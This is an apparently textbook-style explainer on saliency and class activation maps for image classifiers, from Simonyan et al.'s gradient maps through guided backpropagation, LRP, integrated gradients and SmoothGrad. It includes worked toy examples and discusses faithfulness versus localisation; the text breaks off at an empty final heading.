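# Saliency maps and class activation maps for explaining image classifiers, from Simonyan et al. to Opti-CAM

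## What a saliency map is and what question it answers

A saliency map is a heatmap over an image that scores each pixel or region by its influence on a classifier's output. If a classifier has labelled a photograph "boat", the bright areas of the map mark the parts that supposedly produced the label. Most saliency maps are post-hoc explanations, which means that a method computes them from a trained model without changing it. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, contrast this with designing a model to be interpretable from the start. They also limit the aim to a functional understanding, which describes how the output depends on the input without explaining the computation in between.

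Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed class saliency maps for a deep image classifier from its gradients. Class activation maps, which combine a network's internal feature maps into one heatmap, followed in 2015. Much of the later research, through Opti-CAM in 2023, concerns how to weight those feature maps. Researchers have also applied these methods to vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers that propose or analyse such methods, using fairly strict selection criteria.

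In research on human vision, "saliency map" has a different meaning: a prediction of where people will look first in a picture, which researchers test against eye-tracking recordings. A classifier's saliency map depends on the picture, the class and the particular trained model, so a different model can yield a different map for the same picture.

People use these maps for three main reasons. The most pressing is to detect when a classifier relies on the wrong evidence. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found that a neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make the images square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. They missed this when inspecting heatmaps by eye and found it only by clustering the heatmaps of a whole dataset. The second reason is to check a single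 decision, for instance in medical imaging, where a correct label may rest on a background shortcut. The third is to understand the model itself. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), argued that without knowing how and why such networks work, people can improve them only by trial and error.

### From a photograph to a class score

A colour photograph of a boat on a lake, scaled to the common input size of 224 × 224 pixels, reaches the classifier as 150,528 numbers, the red, green and blue intensities of every pixel. A convolutional neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of learned weights. A filter slides across the layer's input, and at each position the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products. The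 sums form a new grid, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs.

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every negative value with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. Without a non-linear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to one linear operation. The grid of activations from channel $k$ is called a feature map and written $A^k$. Pooling layers shrink these grids, for example by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a widely used network, represents the photograph as 2,048 feature maps of 7 × 7 cells, with each cell summarising a broad patch of the original.

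Many networks finish with global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by its mean. A linear layer then turns the means into one number per class, the logit or class score $S_c$:

$$S_c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}+b_c$$

Here $Z$ is the number of cells in a feature map, $w_k^c$ is the learned weight that links channel $k$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant bias. Other networks, including the one Simonyan and colleagues used, have fully connected layers at this point, in which every output depends on every input.

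Softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P_c=\frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{c'}\exp S_{c'}}$$

Suppose a classifier has three classes, with logits of 5 for boat, 3 for aeroplane and 1 for horse. The probabilities are then 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent. If a change to the photograph lowers only the aeroplane logit, from 3 to 1, the probability of "boat" rises to 96.5 per cent, although the boat logit is unchanged. Simonyan and colleagues used logits when they generated images to represent a class, because an optimiser can raise a class's probability by suppressing the other classes. The choice between logit and probability affects saliency maps in the same way.

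The gradient of the score $S_c$ contains, for each input number $x_i$, the derivative $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$, which is the rate at which the score changes as that number changes. If the derivative for one pixel is 0.3, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.003. This estimate holds only for small changes. Turning the pixel from black to white may switch some ReLUs between zero and positive values, which changes the derivative.

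Backpropagation computes all the derivatives in a single backward pass, whereas measuring them by changing one input number at a time would take 150,528 extra runs of the network. It starts at the logit and applies the chain rule layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Global average pooling gives every cell of feature map $k$ the same derivative, $w_k^c/Z$. A ReLU passes the derivative back unchanged where the ReLU's input was positive and sets it to zero elsewhere. Max pooling sends the derivative to the cell that held the largest value, and a convolution becomes a convolution with the filter flipped. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights, but computing a saliency map leaves the weights fixed and uses the derivatives with respect to the pixels.

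### Four questions behind one heatmap

A heatmap looks much the same whatever its numbers mean, and a viewer may take it to answer any of four questions. An invented classifier, small enough to work by hand, keeps them apart. Suppose its boat score depends on two measurements of the photograph, the amount of water $x_1$ and the amount of sail $x_2$:

$$S_{\text{boat}}=2x_1+5x_2$$

The classifier outputs "boat" when the score is at least 2. For the photograph of a rowing boat on a lake, $x_1=3$ and $x_2=0$, so the score is 6.

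**Sensitivity** concerns which pixels would change the score if altered slightly. The derivatives are 2 for water and 5 for sail, so sail ranks as more important even though the photograph contains no sail. This is correct as a measure of sensitivity, because adding a little sail would raise the score faster than adding a little water. Montavon and colleagues use the example of a car detector, where sensitivity analysis identifies what would make an image more or less a car, rather than what makes it a car. The sensitivity scores they describe are squared derivatives, which add up to the squared length of the gradient and have no fixed relation to the classifier's score.

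The same thing happens in trained networks. Lapuschkin and colleagues computed gradient maps for networks that play the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The gradient peaked beside the ball, where a ball would have changed the network's predicted reward most. It gave no weight to the tunnel that the networks had learned to dig through the wall, while heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) marked it. Several of these researchers had helped develop LRP, so they were not neutral judges of which map was better, but the same distinction appears in the toy classifier without a comparison to a rival method.

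**Contribution** concerns how the score divides among the pixels. In the toy case water supplies 2 × 3 = 6 and sail supplies 5 × 0 = 0. A contribution map obeys a conservation rule,

$$\sum_p R_p=S_c,$$

where $R_p$ is the share of pixel $p$. In a linear model without a bias one multiplies each derivative by its input and the shares add up. Deep networks need more elaborate rules; LRP hands the score back from layer to layer and keeps the total constant on the way. A contribution also needs a zero point. Water contributes 6 in comparison with a photograph that has no water, and this reference input is the baseline. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) accordingly separates "local" methods, which describe infinitesimal changes around the image, from "global" ones, which describe a feature's effect against a baseline.

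*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no map can do both jobs, under fairly weak definitions of the two. This is because a linear model of $D$ pixels has $D+1$ parameters, a weight for each pixel and a bias, while a map with one number per pixel has room for only $D$. So when a gradient map and a contribution map of the same photograph disagree, that alone does not show that either is faulty.

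**Sufficiency** concerns which pixels are enough to keep the prediction. A third of the water is enough for "boat", since it gives the toy classifier a score of 2. Any third will do, so the sufficient region need not be unique. Dabkowski and Gal, in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017), define the smallest sufficient region as the smallest part of an image that alone allows a confident classification. They pair it with the smallest destroying region, the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification. The two can differ a good deal, as in the toy example, where more than two thirds of the water must be removed to bring the score below 2. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a photograph with two dogs, where keeping either dog may preserve the label "dog" but covering only one may not change it.

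A sufficient region may also look little like the object. In one of Dabkowski and Gal's examples, the classifier was over 90 per cent confident of "seal" from a fragment with whiskers and parts of a face, which they thought even a person would struggle to recognise. The space around the fragment must also be filled with something, and black, grey or blurred filling can itself be evidence for some class, so a test of sufficiency always tests the filling as well.

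**Localisation** is the question of where the object is. The boat in the photograph is a wooden hull, which the toy formula does not include, so a correct answer to any of the other three questions would miss it. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large gradients to coincide with the object, which is reasonable if the classifier uses the object. Training on image labels alone does not guarantee that it will. If every photograph labelled "boat" contains water, a water detector fits the labels as well as a boat detector does. Kolesnikov (2016), in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, traced localisation failures to this ambiguity, as with trains that always appear with tracks and snowmobiles that always appear with snow. Boats were also among the classes that were hard to locate with weakly supervised methods.

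### A boat recognised by its water

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) describes a real classifier much like the toy one. The paper compares two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs with 20 classes of object and a box drawn around each object. One was a convolutional network, trained first on the much larger ImageNet collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds summary statistics of hand-designed texture descriptors to a linear classifier. On boats, the network reached an average precision of 77.2 per cent and the Fisher vector model 70.9 per cent, a much smaller gap than on sheep (74.0 against 49.6). A reader could conclude from these figures that both models had learned what boats look like.

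The LRP heatmaps, however, placed most of the relevance on the boat for the network and on the water below it for the Fisher vector model. To measure this reliance on context across classes, Bach and colleagues divided the average positive relevance per pixel outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it. The Fisher vector model had especially high ratios for boats and aeroplanes, which appear with water and sky.

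Relying on heatmaps alone would be circular here, since their accuracy is part of what is in doubt. Lapuschkin and colleagues later reported that removing the background hurt the Fisher vector model's predictions. They also gave both models a photograph of a shipwreck on land. The network still treated the outline of the wreck as evidence for "boat", whereas the Fisher vector model found strong evidence against "boat" and predicted "aeroplane". This is a single example, but it fits the other evidence. The Fisher vector model also recognised many horses by a copyright tag that appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs, and pasting the tag into a picture of a sports car changed its output to "horse".

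In some photographs the Fisher vector model even assigned negative relevance to the boats themselves, meaning that they lowered the score for their own class, because they covered up water. The water contributes to the score, and a crop of it would presumably be enough for the prediction. Uncovering more water behind the hull would presumably raise the score. The box around the boat is an answer only to the question of localisation.

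This is why faithfulness and localisation have to be distinguished. Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model's output depends on, regardless of what a person expects to see. A map's localisation is how well it overlaps the labelled object. For the Fisher vector model, a heatmap on the water is faithful even though it overlaps the boat badly. A heatmap on the hull would overlap the boat well but mislead anyone who wanted to know how the model worked. Eshghi and colleagues observe more generally that a faithful map can expose a shortcut that people do not want the model to use.

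Overlap with a box is therefore evidence of faithfulness only if one already knows that the classifier relies on the object, which is often what one hoped to learn from the map. *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (2018) gives an extreme example in which an image consists of two identical copies side by side. One classifier uses only the left half and another only the right, and both are equally accurate. Their faithful maps share no pixels, so no single box around an object could be the right standard for both.

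The relevance ratio of Bach and colleagues uses bounding boxes to measure the classifier rather than the heatmap. It assumes the heatmap is right, which is legitimate once there is separate evidence for it. They tested their heatmaps by disturbing image regions in order of relevance, and the Fisher vector model's score changed more than when they disturbed regions in random order.

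## The first class saliency maps from gradients, 2013–2014

Researchers used gradients to explain single predictions before Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep image classifiers. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) explained a prediction by the gradient of the class probability at the data point being classified. They kept the sign of each entry because it gives the direction in which a feature would have to change. They drew the gradients for handwritten digits of 16 × 16 pixels as images, with dark strokes marking what would have to be added to a "two" to turn it into an "eight".

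Their best evidence came from a classifier trained to predict whether a compound causes mutations from counts of 142 molecular substructures. They ranked the substructures by their average gradient over 4,512 test compounds. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists knew to cause mutations came near the top, and the five known to counteract them had an average rank of 138. Photographs rarely allow such a check because nobody has an independent list of the pixels a classifier should use. The brightness of a single pixel also means very little by itself, unlike the count of a substructure.

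### From a linear score to a heatmap

Simonyan and colleagues start from a classifier whose score is linear in the pixels:

$$S_c(I)=w_c^{\top}I+b_c$$

Here $I$ is the image written as a column of numbers, $w_c$ holds a weight for each number, and $b_c$ is a constant. The magnitude of each weight measures how strongly its pixel affects the score. Such a classifier would have the same saliency map for every image, because the weights do not depend on $I$.

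The score of a deep network is not linear, but near a particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it. This approximation is the first-order Taylor expansion:

$$S_c(I)\approx S_c(I_0)+w^{\top}(I-I_0),\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The gradient has taken the place of the fixed weights, and it differs from image to image because different ReLUs are active. In a colour photograph it has three entries per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of each and keep the largest, so the saliency of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is

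$$M_{ij}=\max_{q\in\{R,G,B\}}\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijq}}\right|$$

For the examples in their paper they computed ten maps, on cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph, and averaged them.

If the gradient at one pixel is (0.2, −0.7, 0.1) for red, green and blue, its saliency is 0.7, the largest absolute value of the three. The green derivative is negative, so lowering green by 0.1 raises the score by about 0.07. The map shows only the 0.7, so a viewer cannot tell which colour matters or in which direction. A pixel with the gradient (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) would look identical, although brightening it would raise the score and brightening the first pixel would lower it slightly.

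In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that discarding the gradient's sign by taking absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet, and suggested that the sign there depends on context. The derivatives would be negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one, though both are evidence for "ball". The sign is informative for the handwritten digits they used, which are always white on black. They also found that a few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest, so a map can come out almost black unless these values are capped before display.

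A large gradient at a pixel means only that a small change to that pixel alone would change the score quickly, though the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still describes such a pixel as one the network is "looking at". A dark region of the map may also matter a great deal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a feature can change a prediction substantially yet have a gradient near zero where the score is locally flat, a problem known as saturation. The map also doesn't show what happens when several pixels change together. If two neighbours have derivatives of 0.7 and −0.7, both appear bright, but brightening both by the same small amount barely changes the score.

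### An image made to represent a class

Simonyan and colleagues used the same gradient for another purpose, which they called class model visualisation. Instead of explaining a photograph, they generated an image that the network scores highly for a chosen class:

$$I^{*}=\arg\max_I\; S_c(I)-\lambda\lVert I\rVert_2^2$$

The penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the pixel values from growing without limit. Simonyan and colleagues started with an image of zeros and repeatedly adjusted its pixels along the gradient, keeping the network's weights fixed. They then added the average training image. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues had devised this kind of optimisation in 2009 for networks trained without labels. The resulting images combine several aspects of a class but do not look like photographs. Montavon and colleagues describe images made with this penalty as mostly grey, with a few edges and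 patches of colour, and often unnatural.

When Simonyan and colleagues maximised the probability instead of the logit, the images came out less distinct. The derivative of the probability shows how the other classes interfere:

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i}=P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}-\sum_{c'}P_{c'}\frac{\partial S_{c'}}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The sum runs over all classes, so lowering the competitors' logits also counts as progress, which is why they preferred the logit.

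However, a pixel can have nonzero saliency in a logit map without affecting the class probabilities. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the logits for boat, aeroplane and horse all at the rate of 0.3. A logit map gives the pixel a saliency of 0.3 for "boat", but none of the three probabilities changes. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) discusses this kind of case. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) conclude more generally that adding the same function $g(I)$ to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged for every image, but changes the gradient of each logit by $\nabla g$, which one can choose freely. Two classifiers that make identical predictions can therefore have entirely different logit maps.

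Ordinary training does not add such a function on purpose, yet the logit maps of ordinary networks tend to follow objects. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a logit also roughly measures how typical an image is of its class. They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, by training a network so that this implicit measure matched the real images better. The gradients became more structured, but accuracy fell from 78.0 to 72.2 per cent. Making the match worse made the gradients less structured. If they are right, a logit gradient indicates what would make the photograph a more typical boat, which may differ from what separates boats from aeroplanes. The synthesised class images would then be peaks of the same measure.

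### From heatmap to bounding box

Simonyan and colleagues also entered their maps in the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge (ILSVRC-2013), where a system has to name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it. They had trained their network on image labels alone. Because the gradient may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as an animal's head, they used the map as a starting point for GraphCut, an algorithm that divides an image into foreground and background by colour.

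The procedure took the pixels above the 95% quantile of saliency as examples of the object's colours, and those below the 30% quantile as examples of the background. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, that is about 2,500 foreground and 15,000 background pixels. GraphCut then assigned every pixel to the foreground or the background. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest connected piece of foreground, drew a box around it, and repeated the process for each of the network's five top-ranked classes. An answer counted as correct if at least one of the five boxes had the right label and was sufficiently accurate.

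This gave a top-5 error of 46.4 per cent. The winner, a New York University system described in *OverFeat* (2013), used a box predictor trained on annotated boxes and had an error of 29.9 per cent. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) lists the two teams' errors on classification alone as 15.2 and 14.2 per cent, so most of the gap probably came from the boxes, not the labels.

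The method got more than half the answers right without any training on boxes, which suggests that the gradients concentrate around objects. Simonyan and colleagues also note that they beat their own entry from the year before, a fully supervised system with an error of 50.0 per cent. But that system used a different classifier, so the improvement does not isolate the value of the map. GraphCut also contributed to the result, and the paper reports no control, such as one that took its foreground colours from the centre of every image. The result is evidence about localisation rather than faithfulness. Simonyan and Zisserman won the same task in 2014 with an error of 25.3 per cent, using a network trained to predict boxes (*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, 2014).

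### Three ways back through a ReLU

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus had worked on the related problem of finding the pattern in an image that caused a particular activation inside the network. Their deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, sets every other activation in the layer to zero and works backwards to the pixels. At a max-pooling layer, it returns each value to the position that held the maximum during the forward pass, recorded in variables called switches. It then applies a ReLU to the values and convolves them with the layer's flipped filters.

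One feature map in the fifth layer responded strongly to photographs that seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed grass in the background of each. Zeiler and Fergus also used the method to examine the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet challenge. They found artefacts in its second layer and traced them to the first layer's filters moving four pixels at a time. They reduced the step to two pixels and the filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7, and classification improved.

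Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvnet performs the same operations as backpropagation except at the ReLUs. Let $z$ be the number that entered a ReLU on the forward pass and $g$ the number that arrives from above on the way back. The plain gradient passes $g$ on if $z$ is positive. A deconvnet passes it on if $g$ itself is positive, whatever $z$ was. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two conditions in guided backpropagation, which passes $g$ on only if both numbers are positive. Four units are enough to show the difference:

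| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input $z$ | 2 | −1 | 3 | −4 |
| Backward value $g$ | 5 | 6 | −7 | −8 |
| Plain gradient | 5 | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 2 was switched off, so a small change to the image cannot affect the score through it, but the deconvnet still passes back 6. Unit 3 was active and lowers the score, but guided backpropagation discards its gradient. If one pixel feeds all four units with a weight of 1, its true derivative is 5 − 7 = −2, so brightening the pixel lowers the score. The deconvnet gives it 11 and guided backpropagation gives it 5, both with the wrong sign. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that neither method computes a true gradient.

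Springenberg et al. introduced guided backpropagation because their network had no max-pooling layers and hence no switches, and without switches the deconvnet produced no recognisable structure for the higher layers. Guided backpropagation produced sharp pictures with or without switches. Its pictures also looked cleaner than the deconvnet's on a standard network trained with max-pooling, so the unusual architecture does not explain the whole difference. All these comparisons were made by eye, and later tests with randomised weights cast doubt on how much the sharp pictures depend on what the network has learned.

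### Why the maps look speckled

Plain gradient maps of photographs usually look grainy, with bright pixels scattered over both object and background. One cause is that the slope of a function can vary far more than its value. Take

$$S(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$$

If a score is $x+0.01\sin(1000x)$, the sine term changes it by at most 0.01, but the slope, $1+10\cos(1000x)$, varies between −9 and 11. In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps whenever a small change to the image switches a unit on or off. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the derivatives for a single pixel while adding noise too faint to see. The network kept giving the right label, but the derivatives fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest entry of the gradient. This led them to average maps over noisy copies of an image.

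Layers that shrink a network's feature maps add a more regular pattern to the gradients. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, moving two pixels at a time over a uniform image. Each pixel meets only one of the four weights, so the gradient of the summed output repeats those four numbers across the image, even though the pixels are identical. Taking absolute values would hide this pattern, but only because the weights all have the same magnitude. In *Saliency Strikes Back* (2023), Muzellec, Fel and colleagues found that fine-grained variation in the gradients of a ResNet-50 jumped at each max-pooling layer. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend, and replacing max-pooling with average pooling reduced the effect.

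Researchers disagree about whether the speckle is an error. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) covered the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a 10 × 10 patch of random values. The trained network's gradients were not zero on the patch, and Kim and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can be untruthful. But the experiment shows only that the patch is useless for predicting the label. A non-zero gradient means that the score responds to the patch, however slightly, and training need not remove that response. Kim and colleagues' own explanation is compatible with this, since they argue that networks pass irrelevant features through their ReLUs instead of filtering them out.

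In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained networks that differed only in how sharply their ReLUs bend, and the smoother networks had smoother gradients. The grain therefore reflects abrupt changes in the function that the network computes, and a method that smooths the map afterwards describes a different function. Muzellec and colleagues, however, removed the finest variation from the gradient and found that it still predicted the network's response to small perturbations almost as well.

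The speckle can be a correct derivative and still matter little when many pixels change together, because nearby positive and negative entries largely cancel. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) leaves open whether the speckle encodes anything the model has learned, but the untrained ResNet-50 suggests that at least part of it does not.

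## Correcting the raw gradient, 2015–2017

Gradient maps are speckled, and saturation leaves some pixels dark even though the prediction depends on them. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers proposed separate remedies for these two defects.

### A score that has stopped rising

The function $f(x)=\min(x,1)$ rises with slope 1 until $x$ reaches 1, then stays constant. Suppose $x$ is the amount of water in a photograph, $f$ is the boat score, and the photograph has $x=2$. The derivative is 0 because slightly more or less water doesn't change the score. A gradient map therefore leaves the water dark, even though removing all of it would lower the score from 1 to 0.

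Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this function to show that gradients break a rule they call sensitivity. Under this rule, if a photograph and its baseline differ in a single feature and have different scores, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution, or share of the credit for the score.

Multiplying the gradient by the input, as Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues did in 2016 to make heatmaps sharper, does not help here because the product is 2 × 0 = 0.

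Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP, which divides up the score itself. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a weight $w_{ij}$ into unit $j$ of the next layer, the basic rule gives it the relevance

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}a_{i'}w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

For each unit $j$ the fractions add up to 1, so the conservation rule holds at every layer:

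$$\sum_i R_i=\sum_j R_j=S_c$$

The fractions become unstable when the denominator is close to zero. A common variant, LRP-ε, adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes conservation only approximate. Biases cause another problem. If a network computes $\min(x,1)$ as $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, the ReLU outputs 0 at $x=2$. The whole score then comes from the constant 1, so the rule cannot assign any of it to the input.

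### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues kept the derivative but measured it at many points. They chose a baseline image $x'$, usually a black one, and followed the straight line from the baseline to the photograph $x$. Their method, integrated gradients, averages each pixel's derivative along this line and multiplies it by the pixel's total change:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

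The path from a baseline of 0 to $x=2$ passes through the points $2\alpha$, with $\alpha$ going from 0 to 1. The derivative of the score $\min(x,1)$ is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is 1/2. The attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the increase in the score between the baseline and $x=2$.

This agreement holds in general. Let $g(\alpha)=S_c(x'+\alpha(x-x'))$ be the score along the path. By the chain rule,

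$$g'(\alpha)=\sum_i(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial S_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$\sum_i\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=g(1)-g(0)=S_c(x)-S_c(x')$$

The attributions therefore add up to the change in score from the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations usually bring the attributions' total within 5 per cent of the actual change in score, and they recommend checking the total for every image.

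They judged their maps of photographs mostly by eye, but they had firmer evidence from a chemistry network, where the attributions led them to a flaw they could confirm independently. Several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. When the researchers inspected the architecture, they found that it did not fully combine the features of atoms and atom pairs.

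Sundararajan and colleagues also required implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every input must receive the same attributions. LRP does not meet this requirement. Their counterexample consists of two small networks:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

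These formulas define the same function, and both output 1 at $x_1=3$, $x_2=1$. The basic LRP rule attributes 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ for the formula on the left, but 2 and −1 for the one on the right. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. LRP's attributions sum to the score in each network, so conservation alone does not determine how to divide it. The discrepancy is a fault if the goal is to understand the classifier as a function, but someone studying the computation inside a particular network may want the attributions to differ.

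Integrated gradients, gradient times input and LRP-ε give the same result in some networks. If a ReLU network has no biases and black pixels enter it as zeros, halving the brightness of the whole photograph halves the score, and the gradient stays the same as the photograph dims to black. Integrated gradients from a black baseline therefore equals gradient times input. LRP-ε also equals gradient times input in these networks when its added constant is negligible, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes.

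### What a black baseline hides

The factor $(x_i-x'_i)$ means that a pixel with the same value in the photograph and the baseline gets an attribution of zero. With a black baseline, no black pixel can appear in the map, no matter how much the classifier depends on it.

Suppose a classifier recognises boats by a dark hull against a bright sky, with the score

$$S=x_2(1-x_1)$$

where $x_1$ is the brightness of the hull and $x_2$ that of the sky, both between 0 and 1. A black hull under a white sky scores 1, and lightening the hull or darkening the sky would lower the score. From a black baseline, integrated gradients gives the sky 1 and the hull 0. From a white baseline, it gives the hull 1 and the sky 0. A mid-grey baseline gives each 0.375, because the baseline itself already scores 0.25.

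Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that scores near zero and conveys no signal. In this example, the black image and the white image both score zero, yet they produce opposite maps. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for black because it signifies the absence of objects and may show edges more cleanly, but they accept that an image of random noise would also convey no signal.

Changing the baseline's colour only changes which pixels are affected. Qi, Khorram and Li (2020), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, used a grey baseline and found many false positives at white and black pixels, which are the furthest from grey. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls a baseline of zeros "almost always wrong" for images and prefers a blurred or average image. But the average ImageNet image is a uniform grey, as the survey mentions, and blurring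 leaves the middle of a large uniform area unchanged, so the middle would receive almost no attribution. Another option is to average the attributions over many baselines drawn from the training images. Pixels of any colour can then receive attribution, but the map explains the difference from an average score and takes more computation.

### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, is a remedy for the speckle. It adds random noise to the photograph $n$ times and averages the gradients of the copies:

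$$\mathrm{SG}_i(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\frac{\partial S_c(x+\varepsilon_m)}{\partial x_i},\qquad \varepsilon_m\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)$$

The standard deviation $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) gives a recommended $\sigma$ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses about 50 copies.

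As $n$ grows, the average approaches the gradient of a smoothed score, $\tilde S_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}[S_c(x+\varepsilon)]$, the network's average score over noisy versions of the photograph. This follows because, under mild conditions, taking the average and the derivative in either order gives the same result.

The effect can be strong. For example, the slope of $x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ varies between −9 and 11. Averaging over noise multiplies the sine term by $e^{-(1000\sigma)^2/2}$. With $\sigma=0.003$, the smoothed slope stays between 0.89 and 1.11. With $\sigma=0.01$, it is almost exactly 1, but an estimate from 50 random copies still has a standard error of about 1 because the individual slopes differ so much.

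*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) attributes SmoothGrad's clearer maps to noise cancelling out while the main signal remains. This assumes the gradient's fluctuations are noise, but they may be correct derivatives of the score. Smilkov and colleagues were more cautious, calling their account of noisy gradients a conjecture and allowing that SmoothGrad might sharpen maps for another reason, such as random noise affecting some textures more than others.

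SmoothGrad's output also depends on whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging the gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines SmoothGrad with absolute values taken before averaging and points out that the result is then not the gradient of any smoothed score. For the sine example with $\sigma=0.01$, this version gives about 6.4 instead of 1, because positive and negative slopes no longer cancel. Different papers may therefore report different quantities as SmoothGrad maps.

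SmoothGrad does little to fix saturation unless the noise is strong enough to move the input out of the flat region. For $\min(x,1)$ at $x=2$ with $\sigma=0.2$, fewer than one noisy copy in a million falls below 1, so the average gradient is still practically zero. Smilkov and colleagues also averaged integrated gradients over noisy copies, which combines the two remedies.

### The appeal to axioms

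Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because no experimental test they could think of could tell whether a bad result came from the attribution method, the model or an unnatural test image. Besides implementation invariance and completeness, they required linearity, meaning that the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks equal the same weighted sum of each network's attributions. They also required zero attribution for any feature that does not affect the score. They argued that only methods that integrate gradients along a path satisfy all four axioms, and that only the straight path also treats interchangeable features alike.

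In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later work found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims. They prove four corrected versions, each showing that integrated gradients is the only method in a class of attribution methods that satisfies a particular set of axioms. These results restore the justification for using the straight path, but they don't determine which baseline to use.

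Reasonable axioms can also support a different division of credit. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$, with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives the whole score of 1 to $x_1$, the input that limits it. The Shapley–Shubik method, from the economics of cost sharing, switches the inputs on one at a time, averages over every order, and gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

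### What one can infer from an attribution

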